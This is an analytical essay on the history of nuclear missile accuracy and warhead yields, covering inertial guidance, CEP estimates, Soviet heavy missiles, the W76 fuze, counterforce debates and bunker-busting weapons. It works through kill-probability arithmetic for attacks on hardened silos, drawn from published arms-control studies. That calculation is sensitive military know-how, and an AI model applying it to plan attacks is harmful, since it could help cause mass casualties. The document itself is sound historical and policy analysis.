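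Multiple warheads account for little of the fall in megatonnage. Cochran et al. count 2,149 warheads on just over 1,000 land-based missiles in 1983, so about 550 missiles carried three. The first version of these missiles carried three 170-kt warheads, or 0.51 Mt in total. If each replaced a missile with a 1.2-Mt warhead, the change removed about 380 Mt, a tenth of the fall between 1970 and 1976. On submarines, the switch from the Polaris A-3 to the Poseidon could have raised or lowered megatonnage. The Polaris A-3 carried 0.6 Mt, and the Poseidon carried 7 to 14 warheads of 40 to 50 kt, or 0.28 to 0.70 Mt in total.

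The rest of the decline in those years must have come mostly from bombs and older weapons. Cochran and his co-authors mention large retirements of bombs and air-defence warheads, but the air-defence warheads had too little yield to affect the total much. The last Mark 41 left the stockpile in July 1976, at the end of two years in which the total fell by 2,390 Mt.

The figures after 1976 raise a different problem for the compensation view. Von Hippel (2023), in *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*, accepts that high yields were originally justified by uncertainty about target locations and by poor delivery accuracy. He adds that reconnaissance satellites had precisely located most targets by about 1973, and that American long-range missiles later became more accurate. If yields were still mainly compensating for those two errors, they should have kept falling, but the average stayed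 between 0.21 and 0.24 Mt from 1976 to 1990.

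## How missiles became accurate, and who wanted them to be

Atlas had a CEP of about 1.8 km when it went on alert in 1959. By the early 1980s the best Minuteman warheads had a CEP of less than 200 m. Against a silo, that improvement had the same effect as multiplying the yield by about 900. People who attribute the fall in yields to accuracy tend to assume that accuracy improves over time as engineering advances. If it improved only because people wanted it, argued for it and paid for it, their reasons also help explain the fall in yields.

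### How a missile steers, and why it misses

A ballistic missile steers only at the start of its flight. According to *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), an ICBM's main rocket fires for three to five minutes. A smaller rocket then makes the final adjustments and releases the re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect the warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere. These fall without power or guidance for the rest of the half-hour flight. *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories* (Baylor, 2016) plots a flight of 4,600 nautical miles in which the powered climb is very short compared with the free fall. Apart from the effects of the atmosphere, the warhead's position, speed and direction at release determine where it lands.

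Inertial guidance measures all of these without any signal from outside the missile. Its gyroscopes contain spinning wheels that react predictably when turned, and they sit on a platform that can swivel inside the missile. When the missile twists, the gyroscopes sense the movement and small motors turn the platform back, so that it keeps pointing the same way. Accelerometers on the platform measure how hard the engines are pushing in each direction. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, adds up the velocities to get the position, and ends the thrust once the warhead is on a path to its target.

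Accelerometers cannot detect gravity. One in a falling lift would read zero, although the lift is speeding up towards the ground. The computer therefore needs a stored model of the Earth's gravity along the route, and any error in the model causes an error in the missile's course.

Small errors at release cause large misses. Over 10,000 km, the trajectory that takes the least energy requires a speed of about 7.2 km per second, and a warhead travelling just one metre per second too fast lands about 6 km too far. To keep that miss below 100 m, the speed must be correct to within 2 cm per second, or roughly two parts in a million. The tolerance for errors in direction is a little looser. If the platform points a thousandth of a degree to one side of the correct course, the warhead lands about 110 m to that side.

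Bunn and Tsipis write that in some missiles of the early 1980s, faults in the guidance system and disturbances during re-entry could each cause a miss of 100 m or more. Errors in the gravity model, the fuse and the target's estimated position each added several tens of metres. The total of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 100 m and three of 40 m combine to about 157 m rather than 320 m. Halving all three of the small errors would reduce the total by only 12 m. To make a missile much more accurate, engineers had to reduce the largest errors first.

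Re-entry was one of the largest sources of error. The nose cone of an ICBM warhead meets the atmosphere at about 7 km per second and burns away unevenly, which makes the vehicle unstable, and winds push it off course. Stumpf (2025), in *Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation*, traces the change from the first re-entry vehicles, which absorbed heat in thick metal, to later ones with a coating that carried heat away as it burned off. The later vehicles were lighter and more accurate.

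A silo's position is known almost exactly, but a submarine has to work out its own position and speed, and any mistake passes to the missile. Kistiakowsky warned the White House that early Polaris missiles might therefore have navigation and guidance difficulties. Solid-fuel engines, which suited submarines, also made inertial guidance much harder.

### What the missiles achieved

The US government has rarely published CEPs, so the figures below are outside estimates. The Atlas figure comes from The Strategist. Wikipedia's *Minuteman missile* article gives 0.26 nautical miles for Minuteman II, and Bunn and Tsipis give 0.1 for the upgraded Minuteman III. *The US Fleet Ballistic Missile system* (Spinardi 2009) says that a Trident warhead lands within about a hundred yards of its target. The other CEPs are rounded from estimates common in reference books. Estimates for the early missiles can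 differ by a factor of two, partly because a missile's accuracy improved while it was in service.

| Missile | Entered service | Warheads | CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas D | 1959 | 1 × 1.4 Mt | 1.8 km |
| Polaris A-1 | 1960 | 1 × 0.6 Mt | 2–4 km |
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 1 × 1–1.2 Mt | about 2 km |
| Titan II | 1963 | 1 × 9 Mt | 0.9–1.5 km |
| Minuteman II | 1966 | 1 × 1.2 Mt | 0.48 km |
| Minuteman III | 1970 | 3 × 170 kt | 0.3–0.4 km |
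| Minuteman III, upgraded | about 1980 | 3 × 335 kt | 0.19 km |
| Peacekeeper | 1986 | 10 × 300 kt | about 0.1 km |
| Trident II | 1990 | up to 8 × 100 or 455 kt | about 0.1 km |

Yields fall as CEPs fall, but not with every improvement in accuracy. Between Minuteman I and Minuteman II the CEP shrank about fourfold, which would have allowed a yield about 70 times smaller for the same effect on a silo, but the Air Force kept the yield at 1.2 Mt. Around 1980 it halved the CEP of Minuteman III and doubled the yield. In both cases it used the better guidance to threaten harder targets. Titan II was probably more accurate than Minuteman I, yet it had a far larger warhead.

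### Hard targets and the demand for accuracy

In 1954, the year the Teapot Committee accepted inaccurate ICBMs, Wohlstetter and Hoffman of RAND worked out how to protect American bombers from Soviet ICBMs. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) assumed that a Soviet missile fired from 5,500 nautical miles away would have a yield of 0.5 Mt and a CEP of 3 nautical miles. Its lethal radius against a bomber in the open would be 17,400 feet, about the same as its CEP, so it would have a roughly even chance of destroying any one aircraft. About 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of American strategic bombers.

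Their answer was to put the bombers underground. A shelter that could withstand 55 psi would cut the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet. A shelter so strong that only the crater could destroy it would cut the radius to 600 feet. By the kill-probability formula, the missile's chance of destroying one aircraft falls from 0.47 in the open to 0.03 in the weaker shelter and less than 0.001 in the stronger.

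An attacker could overcome the 55-psi shelter with higher yield or better accuracy. With the assumed CEP of 3 nautical miles, an even chance of success would take about 65 Mt. With a yield of 0.5 Mt, it would take a CEP of 3,600 feet, five times better. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that the defence exploited the missile's limited accuracy and payload, and they expected it to work until about the end of the 1960s. It would not work against a bomber that could deliver 25 Mt with a CEP of 1,500 feet, because one such bomb would destroy about half of the 65 aircraft on even the best-protected base.

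They also drew a lesson for American attack plans. The hydrogen bomb had reduced the accuracy needed against cities and industry, and had made them so easy to destroy that planners could turn to Soviet nuclear forces. But the Soviet Union could harden those forces until only a weapon with both a high yield and a low CEP would destroy them, and such targets might become the majority. Wohlstetter and Hoffman therefore wanted studies of accurate bombing systems to consider hardened targets, at a time when the hydrogen bomb seemed to have made accuracy unimportant.

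The shelters protected missiles as well as aircraft, and both countries later built silos. The United States wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet silos. According to Leitenberg, American target plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s.

American officials overestimated how hard the Soviet silos were. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, to show that the silos of the 1960s could withstand no more than 30 psi. In 1979 about two-fifths of all Soviet silos could withstand 150 psi or less, and the strongest could withstand 1,500 psi. American estimates were 5,000 psi and even 15,000 to 25,000 psi.

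The difference mattered to anyone deciding whether existing missiles were accurate enough. Bunn and Tsipis put the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead at about 300 m for a 2,000-psi silo. Scaling from that figure gives one upgraded Minuteman III warhead a 0.80 chance of destroying the hardest silo the Soviet Union had in 1979. Part of the case for still greater accuracy rested on harder silos that did not exist, against which the chance would have been 0.51 at 5,000 psi and 0.29 at 15,000 psi.

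### MacKenzie's argument that accuracy was a choice

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that missiles became accurate because particular laboratories, officers and officials worked to make them so, often despite indifference or opposition from others, and not through any natural tendency of technology. The book won a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science (Chaudhury, 2019, *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*) and became part of the 1990s arguments over how far social forces shape science.

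Much of the evidence concerns Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT and had become famous for a gyroscopic gunsight he developed for the Navy. Koch and Chanoch (2011), in a student essay that shares the book's title, summarise how he won support for inertial navigation. The physicist George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel on guidance, argued that a sealed box could not distinguish its own acceleration from gravity and that the military was wasting its money. Draper called a classified conference and invited Gamow and the groups working on inertial navigation. Gamow stayed away, the military took his absence as an admission of error, and the funding continued.

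Inertial guidance then competed with radio guidance, in which ground stations track the missile and send it corrections. Atlas used both, and engineers were still estimating the accuracy of each in *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (1960). According to Koch and Chanoch, experts considered radio more accurate. Draper's supporters, many of them graduates of a programme he had set up at MIT, replied that accuracy did not matter much for a missile meant to deliver one overwhelming blow. An enemy might also jam radio guidance. Inertial guidance won while its advocates were playing down accuracy, and it later made missiles precise.

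After that, MacKenzie argues, the improvement of gyroscopes became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sponsors paid for better instruments because they expected them to improve, and that money made the improvement possible. Draper promised more accuracy before he knew that he could deliver it, and he used his influence to keep money from rival methods such as sighting on stars. Star sighting later proved useful on Trident missiles, which used it to correct errors in the submarine's estimate of its position.

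MacKenzie's most useful comparison is with civil aviation. Airlines also adopted inertial navigation, but once its error had fallen to about a nautical mile per hour of flight, they had no use for more precision and asked for cheaper and more reliable sets. Accuracy stayed roughly where it was, even though the physics was the same.

Among the military customers, the Air Force had the strongest motive to want accurate missiles. *Minuteman missile* describes the problem that the Navy's submarines posed for the Air Force. A country that wanted only to be certain of retaliating against Soviet cities would do much better with Polaris. The Air Force's missile could be the better weapon against silos, if it was accurate enough. By 1961, Air Force planners were moving firmly towards counterforce.

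The Navy at first had little reason to pursue accuracy. Its first missiles had to survive at sea and destroy cities, and its planners had been willing to accept a CEP of several miles for that purpose. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010), a Norwegian study, treats the early Polaris as a weapon of massive retaliation. The Navy became interested in accuracy later, and *From Polaris to Trident*, Spinardi's history based on interviews with participants, traces the change from missiles fit for cities to Trident II, which could destroy silos.

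Congress also resisted greater accuracy. Around 1970 Senator Edward Brooke opposed warheads that could destroy Soviet silos, because the Soviet Union might take them as preparation for a first strike. President Nixon assured him in December 1969 that the United States had no programme to develop them, and in 1971 the Senate rejected proposals by Senator James Buckley to spend more on accuracy. Policy changed in 1974, when the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, sought more accurate missiles for limited attacks on military targets. Guidance engineers had much the same skills in 1971 as in 1974, so better engineering did not cause the change in policy.

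### Objections to MacKenzie

Draper's salesmanship explains why missiles used inertial guidance better than it explains why their CEPs kept falling for thirty years. Hard silos are the simpler explanation for the falling CEPs, because destroying a silo required precision. RAND had said so in 1954, before any laboratory could achieve that precision. MacKenzie can accept this and still point out that governments did not have to target silos. The disagreement is then mostly about whether counterforce was a reasonable response to Soviet missiles or a mission that suited the Air Force. Polaris shows that the Air Force's interests were part of the reason, since the same government accepted an inaccurate missile when the Navy had a different job for it.

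The Soviet Union is a harder case for him. It had no counterpart to Draper or the Senate, yet its missiles also became more accurate, from a CEP of about 1 km or more in the early 1970s to 220 m in 1988. This looks like a common trend, but the two countries watched and copied each other, so the Soviet improvement is not independent evidence of how technology develops on its own. Podvig finds that accuracy was not a high priority in Moscow, which fits the slower Soviet progress.

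Scientists who disliked social explanations of technology objected more generally that a gyroscope works or fails whatever anyone believes about it. This is true, but it does little to weaken MacKenzie's claim about who paid for which missile instruments. It is a stronger objection to his suggestion that even the measured accuracy of a missile depends partly on social agreement. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie* asks students in what ways testing is not strictly a technical issue, and American specialists argued over a version of that question in the 1970s and 1980s.

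### Whether test ranges show wartime accuracy

A CEP is estimated from test flights over a range that differs from any wartime route. Measuring the misses was difficult at first. Stumpf describes how engineers located impacts in the open ocean with underwater microphones in a deep layer of water that carries sound for thousands of miles. In the wartime trials that proved the method, three stations could locate a source to within about a nautical mile, too coarse to judge a CEP of a quarter of a mile. By the 1980s, radars and telescopes were tracking re-entry vehicles down to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific.

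Bunn and Tsipis give several reasons why the test results might still mislead. The Air Force chose missiles at random from their silos, but then moved them to a test silo in California and replaced the warheads with instruments. Kwajalein, the target area, has some of the calmest weather in the world. The gravity field also varies from place to place, so accurate flights over the Pacific do not show that the gravity model is right for a route over the Arctic. Most Soviet tests covered about 6,500 km, whereas many wartime flights would have been nearly 10,000 km.

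Estimates of accuracy rested on few test flights. A new American ICBM had flown 25 to 30 times when the Air Force first deployed it, and then flew five to ten times a year. If the misses are normally distributed, a CEP calculated from 25 flights has a standard error of about 10 per cent from chance alone. Bunn and Tsipis thought that the CEP in a real attack could easily be 10 per cent worse than the test estimate. In a Soviet attack with two warheads on each Minuteman silo, that would lower the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 66 per cent.

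Errors shared by many missiles are more worrying to an attacker. If one missile's gravity model is wrong, so are those of its neighbours, and they all miss in the same direction. Against 2,000-psi silos, a shared error below about 100 m makes almost no difference, but a larger one could ruin the attack, and no peacetime test would reveal it. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that an attack would destroy only 45 per cent of the silos if unfavourable errors in accuracy, reliability, yield and silo hardness were combined with interference between the warheads' explosions.

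Defenders of the tests have a good answer to much of this criticism. Besides counting misses, engineers analyse the data from every flight, test components on the ground and use a mathematical model to adjust the estimate for longer ranges. Even Bunn and Tsipis were disputing only a tenth of the CEP, after it had shrunk tenfold. The doubts give a cautious attacker reason to hesitate, but they are too small to mean that a 1980 missile was as inaccurate as Atlas.

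But they can give a planner a reason to keep some extra yield. If the CEP turns out 10 per cent worse than expected, it takes 33 per cent more yield to compensate. In 1952 RAND had called the hydrogen bomb insurance against poor aim, and a little extra yield on an accurate missile could still provide that insurance.

### The Soviet Union's heavy missiles

The Soviet Union is the obvious place to look for high yield compensating for poor accuracy, because its guidance lagged and its warheads stayed large. In 1973 it had 210 R-36 missiles (NATO's SS-9), each with a 20-Mt warhead. Together they held 4,200 Mt, more than two-fifths of the yield of the entire American stockpile in 1970. Some of the later R-36M missiles (SS-18) also carried 20 Mt.

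Podvig's figures for CEP and yield come from the Kataev papers and are much better evidence than American estimates from the time. The last column below adds the chance that one working warhead would destroy a 2,000-psi Minuteman silo, scaled from the same 300-m lethal radius.

| Missile | In service from | Warheads | CEP | Chance per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (SS-13) | 1972 | 1 × 0.8 Mt | 1.8 km | 0.02 |
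| UR-100K (SS-11) | 1971 | 1 × 1 Mt | 0.96 km | 0.10 |
| UR-100K, three warheads | 1971 | 3 × 0.22 Mt | 1.2 km | 0.02 |
| R-36M (SS-18), single | 1974 | 1 × 20 Mt | 0.7 km | 0.75 |
| R-36M, eight warheads | 1974 | 4 × 1 Mt, 4 × 0.4 Mt | 0.7 km | 0.17 and 0.10 |
| R-36MUTTH (SS-18) | 1979 | 10 × 0.5 Mt | 0.37 km | 0.35 |
| R-36M2 (SS-18) | 1988 | 10 × 0.8 Mt | 0.22 km | 0.81 |

At a CEP of 0.7 km, the 20-Mt warhead was the only one on the list that could be expected to destroy a particular silo. To that extent the compensation view is right, since a Soviet planner in 1974 had to use a very large explosion to destroy one very hard target.

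The rest of the table does not fit this view well. If yield had been making up for poor guidance, the least accurate missiles should have had the largest warheads. The RT-2 had the worst CEP but carried only 0.8 Mt, and the UR-100K carried 1 Mt or three warheads of 0.22 Mt. The R-36M, which could carry 20 Mt, was more accurate than either. The size of the rocket predicts the yield much better than the CEP does.

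The change to smaller warheads also began before guidance had improved enough to compensate for their lower yield. From 1974 most of the new R-36M missiles carried eight warheads, although their CEP was still 0.7 km. Aimed at eight silos, the eight warheads would have destroyed about 1.1 on average, compared with 0.75 for one 20-Mt warhead. They could also have struck eight airfields or cities. According to Podvig, the main purpose of multiple warheads was to have more available for retaliation after an American attack. By 1980 only 30 of the 20-Mt warheads remained on Soviet missiles.

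The Soviet Union built such large rockets for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes former officials who said that heavy land-based missiles were cheaper and that the country's geography made it hard to deploy submarines. The defence industry also had great influence, and rival design bureaus produced different missiles for the same task. Podvig finds that the government chose its three new missiles of the 1970s largely to satisfy the bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos. The heavy missiles also used liquid fuel, which favoured large payloads. Kistiakowsky had noted that liquid-fuel rockets would for a long time be able to carry more, over greater distances, than solid-fuel rockets of the same weight.

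Interest in accuracy was modest by comparison. In the late 1970s Soviet designers were developing a re-entry vehicle that could steer itself towards its target. The government considered deploying it, but no missile of that period carried one. Podvig argues that a government intent on destroying American silos would have been unlikely to give it up.

American officials credited the missiles that entered service in 1979 with a CEP of 220 to 280 m, but Soviet planners' own estimate was 350 to 400 m. Using an American estimate of a 250 m CEP and a 550 kt yield, Bunn and Tsipis gave a single SS-19 warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. With the 400 kt yield in the Soviet documents and a CEP of 400 m, the chance is 27 per cent. Even the Soviet estimate may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because it comes from flights of about 6,300 km and American silos were 8,000 to 9,000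 km away.

The mistaken estimates strengthened the American demand for accuracy. The United States built Peacekeeper and Trident II partly because it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force and wanted to be able to strike Soviet silos in return. When the Soviet Union did reach a CEP of 220 m in 1988, it increased yield as well. The new SS-18 carried ten warheads of 0.8 Mt each, up from ten of 0.5 Mt on its predecessor.

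## What accurate delivery has done to nuclear warheads and targeting

Trident II made American submarine missiles about as accurate as the best land-based ones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center summary of their longer journal article, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They attribute the increase to better guidance and better ways of determining the submarine's position.

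### From 9 per cent to 90 per cent

By the kill-probability formula, a chance of 0.09 means that the lethal radius is about 0.37 times the CEP, and a chance of 0.90 means that it is about 1.8 times the CEP. Raising the chance from 0.09 to 0.90 therefore requires a fivefold increase in this ratio, which would take a warhead about 120 times as powerful at the same accuracy, or a CEP one-fifth as large with the same warhead. For a 100-kt warhead and a silo that withstands 2,000 psi, the CEP would have to fall from about 430 m to about 90 m, close to the 100 m that analysts give for Trident II.

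Ludvik (2017), reviewing the longer article in *Article Review 88*, reports another assumption in Lieber and Press's model of a modern attack: some warheads fail on the way, but all that arrive hit their targets. If so, most of the remaining 10 per cent is due to unreliability, and aim improved by more than the fivefold figure suggests. Land-based missiles had less to gain, since only about a quarter would have missed in 1985.

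Without misses, an attacker can also send several warheads at one silo. Planners used to worry about fratricide, in which the first warhead's explosion destroys the second and the silo survives both. This no longer matters if every warhead that arrives destroys its target, because a second warhead is then needed only when the first has failed, and a failed warhead doesn't explode. Lieber and Press conclude that an attack could eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying its silo, sending one to each would leave about 20 standing, and sending two would leave about two. If failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.13 with two warheads per silo and 0.82 with three.

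They also claim that accurate weapons can destroy silos with little fallout. Most local fallout is soil that the fireball draws up and that comes down radioactive over the following hours. An explosion high enough to keep its fireball off the ground produces little of it. A small explosion can do this just above a silo because its fireball is small. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, contrast this with the Cold War, when any large counterforce attack would have killed millions of civilians through fallout.

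The accuracy this requires depends on the yield. The table assumes a silo hardened to 2,000 psi and a lethal radius of 160 m for a 100-kt warhead. That radius follows from a kill probability that Hans Kristensen and colleagues calculated for the warhead.

| Yield | Chance at a CEP of 100 m | CEP needed for a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 455 kt | 0.99 | 145 m |
| 100 kt | 0.83 | 88 m |
| 50 kt | 0.67 | 70 m |
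| 8 kt | 0.28 | 38 m |
| 0.3 kt | 0.04 | 13 m |

The last row shows the lowest yield in the American arsenal, about 300 tons of TNT. Raising the burst to avoid fallout shortens its reach along the ground, so the weapon must be more accurate than the table shows. An attack on silos with almost no fallout therefore needs something like a guided bomb, because a ballistic missile with a CEP of 100 m is not accurate enough. Lieber and Press want weapons that combine high accuracy, flexible yield and prompt delivery. A guided bomb can have high accuracy and flexible yield, but the aircraft carrying it needs hours to arrive, which gives an opponent time to move or launch its missiles.

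### A fuze that corrects for range error

Trident II carries two main types of warhead, the 100-kt W76 and the 455-kt W88 (475 kt according to Responsible Statecraft). A 100-kt explosion at a suitable height produces 10,000 psi on the ground out to roughly 100 m, which is about the missile's CEP. With its original fuze, the W76 had an even chance of destroying a silo hardened to that pressure, and the Navy aimed it mainly at softer targets such as military bases. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes how a new fuze improved the W76's odds against hard silos without making the missile more accurate.

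The original fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height. Warheads come down at a slant, so one that is going to land beyond the silo passes over it first. By the time the warhead reached the fixed height and exploded, it was too far past the silo to destroy it, although moments earlier it had flown through a dome-shaped region where an explosion would have done so.

The new fuze adjusts the height at which the warhead detonates. When the warhead is 60 to 80 km up, the fuze measures its altitude and compares it with the altitude on the planned path. A warhead that is too high will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it sooner, while it is above the silo. Planners also move the aim point about one CEP beyond the target, so that warheads that would have fallen short come down near the silo and most of the others pass over it. The fuze can only change where along its path the warhead detonates,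 so it can't correct a miss to one side.

Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the fuze raises the W76's kill probability against a 10,000-psi silo to 0.86. By the formula, raising it from 0.5 to 0.86 without the fuze would require cutting the CEP from 100 m to 59 m or increasing the yield about 4.8 times, to 480 kt. That is very nearly the yield of the W88, which explains how the smaller W76 could be used against silos that planners had reserved for the W88. The share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hard targets rose from about a fifth to all of them in the decade to 2017.

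The size of the gain depends on how hard the silos are. The American military assumes 10,000 psi or more for the silos of Russia's SS-18 and Topol missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues put almost all other hardened targets at about 2,000 psi. Against those, the old fuze already gave a 0.83 chance of destroying the target, and the new one gives 0.99. If American officials still overestimate how hard silos are, as they did in the 1970s, the W76 was better at destroying silos, even with the old fuze, than the Navy's use of it suggested.

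The Navy had used similar fuze technology on the W88 since that warhead was new, and a 1994 government study recognised that it could also improve the W76. The United States was short of weapons for hard targets. The Air Force was due to give up Peacekeeper, its best weapon against silos, under an arms-control treaty, the Navy had only about 400 W88s, and the country was not producing new high-yield warheads. The new fuze offered a way to get more hard-target weapons, and the Navy received the first W76s fitted with it in 2009.

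The Navy kept its larger warheads, the W88s. According to Kristensen and colleagues, an attack with two W76s on each of Russia's 136 silo-based missiles would use 272 warheads, about a fifth of the total on American long-range missiles. Using the smaller W76s against silos would free the W88s for harder targets, including command posts deep underground.

### Whether a disarming attack would work

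Even with two W76s on each silo, about three of the 136 missiles would survive if the silos withstood 10,000 psi, and more if some warheads failed. But most objections to Lieber and Press concern weapons that are not in silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could realistically have 400 to 500 warheads on submarines at sea, and these could survive an American attack that destroyed every silo.

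Lieber and Press answer that better sensors are making it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles. The United States struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but it now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. At times in the Cold War, American forces trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

Ludvik accepts the trend but thinks they may overstate how far it has gone. Because information about modern submarines is secret, they had to rely on Cold War data, which shows how vulnerable submarines were then but leaves their present vulnerability uncertain. They analyzed mobile missiles using North Korea's roads, and conceded in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

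Better aim also does little against a missile whose position is unknown. Kristensen and colleagues describe how American planners might deal with Russian launchers hidden in forests. About 125 Minuteman warheads could set fire to some 8,000 square miles of woodland, or 64 square miles each, to destroy or expose the launchers. An attacker who can't locate the target goes back to destroying the area around it, as the Royal Air Force did in 1941 and as the Joint Chiefs proposed to do with 50-Mt bombs.

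The doubts about test flights apply here too, and Lieber and Press add others in arguing that the United States should not rely on conventional weapons against nuclear forces. Jamming, air defences and bad weather can all reduce accuracy, and they argue, as RAND once did for far larger yields, that a nuclear weapon's larger destructive radius insures against this by providing "a critical margin of error".

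James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that counterforce would give the United States little protection. His case is strong for Russia. Any silo missiles that Russia launched on warning would be gone before the American warheads landed, and several hundred warheads at sea could destroy every large American city. The question is more open for a country with a few dozen weapons, because destroying most of them could save many lives. But Lieber and Press write that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given time and motivation.

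### Whether accuracy has lowered yields

The average American warhead seems to have about the same yield as it did at the end of the Cold War. It should be much smaller if accuracy were steadily replacing yield. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022), from a series of independent estimates, lists 3,220 warheads for long-range ballistic missiles and air-launched cruise missiles, with a combined full yield of about 647 Mt, or 0.20 Mt each. The whole stockpile averaged 0.21 Mt in 1990. The comparison is imperfect because the 1990 figure includes thousands of small battlefield weapons that the United States later scrapped, but the yields of particular missile warheads have also changed little. Minuteman III still carries the 335-kt warhead that it received around 1980, and the W76 has gone from 100 kt to about 90.

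Another 288 bombs for long-range aircraft, with maximum yields of 360 kt to 1.2 Mt, bring the 2022 total to between 750 and 990 Mt. That is a sixth to a little over a fifth of the 1990 megatonnage, and the number of weapons was also about a sixth of what it was in 1990. Nearly all of the fall in American megatonnage since 1990 therefore came from cutting the number of weapons.

Three weapons are usually cited as evidence that accuracy has lowered yields. The largest reduction, more than twentyfold, came in 1997, when the B61-11, with an estimated yield of 340 to 400 kt, replaced the B53, the 9-Mt bomb that the Joint Chiefs had counted on for hardened targets in the 1960s. The B61-11 can use a lower yield because its reinforced casing lets it bury itself before it explodes. An explosion a few metres underground sends far more energy into the ground than one at the surface, so it shakes a bunker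 much harder. Better aim does not explain the reduction, because the first B61 bomb with precision guidance was the later B61-12, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*.

The B61-12 is a better example. It has a guided tail and a maximum yield of about 50 kt, compared with about 360 kt for the older B61-7. By the cube-root rule, roughly halving the CEP makes up for that difference against a silo. According to the online reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, production ended in December 2024 after about 230 bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States keeps about 100 tactical bombs at bases in Europe.

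The third weapon is the W76-2, a version of the W76 with a yield of about 8 kt, a little over half that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Navy received a small number in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the 2022 estimate is 25. The government wanted the W76-2 so that it could answer a small Russian nuclear strike with a small one, and accuracy had little to do with the decision. With an ordinary fuze and a CEP of 100 m, the warhead has only about a 0.28 chance against a 2,000-psi silo. Against an airfield or a military base, 8 kt would have been nearly certain to succeed even at the 430 m CEP that the 1985 figure implies, so the government could have had such a weapon decades earlier.

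The B61-13 is evidence against the idea that accurate delivery removes the need for high yields, because the United States chose to build it when it already had the accurate 50-kt B61-12. The B61-13 has the B61-12's guided tail and, by most accounts, the B61-7's yield of about 360 kt, seven times that of the B61-12. NNSA (2026) describes that yield as suited to "certain harder and large-area military targets". At equal accuracy, the B61-13 has nearly twice the lethal radius of the B61-12 and covers about 3.7 times the area. On 10 September 2026 the agency announced that it had finished the last major nuclear components for the bomb. Few are being built, and according to the online reference page, each replaces one B61-12.

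The largest American weapon, the B83-1, with a yield of up to 1.2 Mt, was also still in the stockpile in November 2026.

Russia and China have also kept some very large yields. Outside analysts credit some versions of China's DF-5, a liquid-fuelled missile in silos since the 1980s, with a single warhead of several megatons. The DF-5 is old and not very accurate, which fits the compensation view, but it is also large enough to lift such a warhead, and China long planned only to retaliate against cities. China's newer solid-fuelled missiles carry much smaller warheads. The evidence for Russia is thinner. Its heavy missiles had mostly moved to warheads below a megaton by the 1980s. The main exception is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russian reports credit with a yield of about 2 Mt. Its targets are ports and coastal cities, where a small CEP would hardly matter.

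### Targets that accuracy cannot reach

Bunkers are now the main reason for wanting high yields. A warhead can miss a silo only horizontally, but a bunker also lies some distance below the closest point a bomb can reach. Kristensen and colleagues mention Russian command posts with rooms as deep as 800 feet, or about 244 m. A bomb that lands 100 m to one side of such a room is about 264 m from it, and one that lands 10 m to one side is about 244 m from it. If the shock weakened equally in every direction, cutting the miss from 100 m to 10 m would have the same effect as increasing the yield by about a quarter. Against a silo, the same improvement is equivalent to multiplying the yield by a thousand.

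The United States has only one earth-penetrating bomb for deep targets, the B61-11, and fewer than 100 reportedly exist. According to *Counterforce Revisited*, a 2005 article in International Security, the Bush administration called for a better ability to destroy buried or hardened facilities, chemical and biological agents, and mobile targets in its 2001 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2005, Congress stopped work on a new penetrator, which might have used the B83.

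TWZ's *New Nuclear Bunker Buster Bomb Plans Revealed*, a May 2026 article from a defence news site, reports that officials then considered replacing the B61-11 with the B61-12. They reasoned that the B61-12's greater accuracy would make up for its lower yield and shallower penetration, but later abandoned the plan. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether accuracy could replace yield against buried targets, and the government decided that it could not do so well enough.

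Its latest project is the Nuclear Deterrent System-Air-delivered (NDS-A). An NNSA spokesperson told TWZ that it would give the president more options against hard and deeply buried targets. Congress gave the Air Force $39 million and then $57 million for a prototype in fiscal 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype*. For fiscal 2027, NNSA asked for about $100 million for a new budget line for future weapons, including the NDS-A. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, thinks two other new weapons share that line. The government has not published the NDS-A's yield or design.

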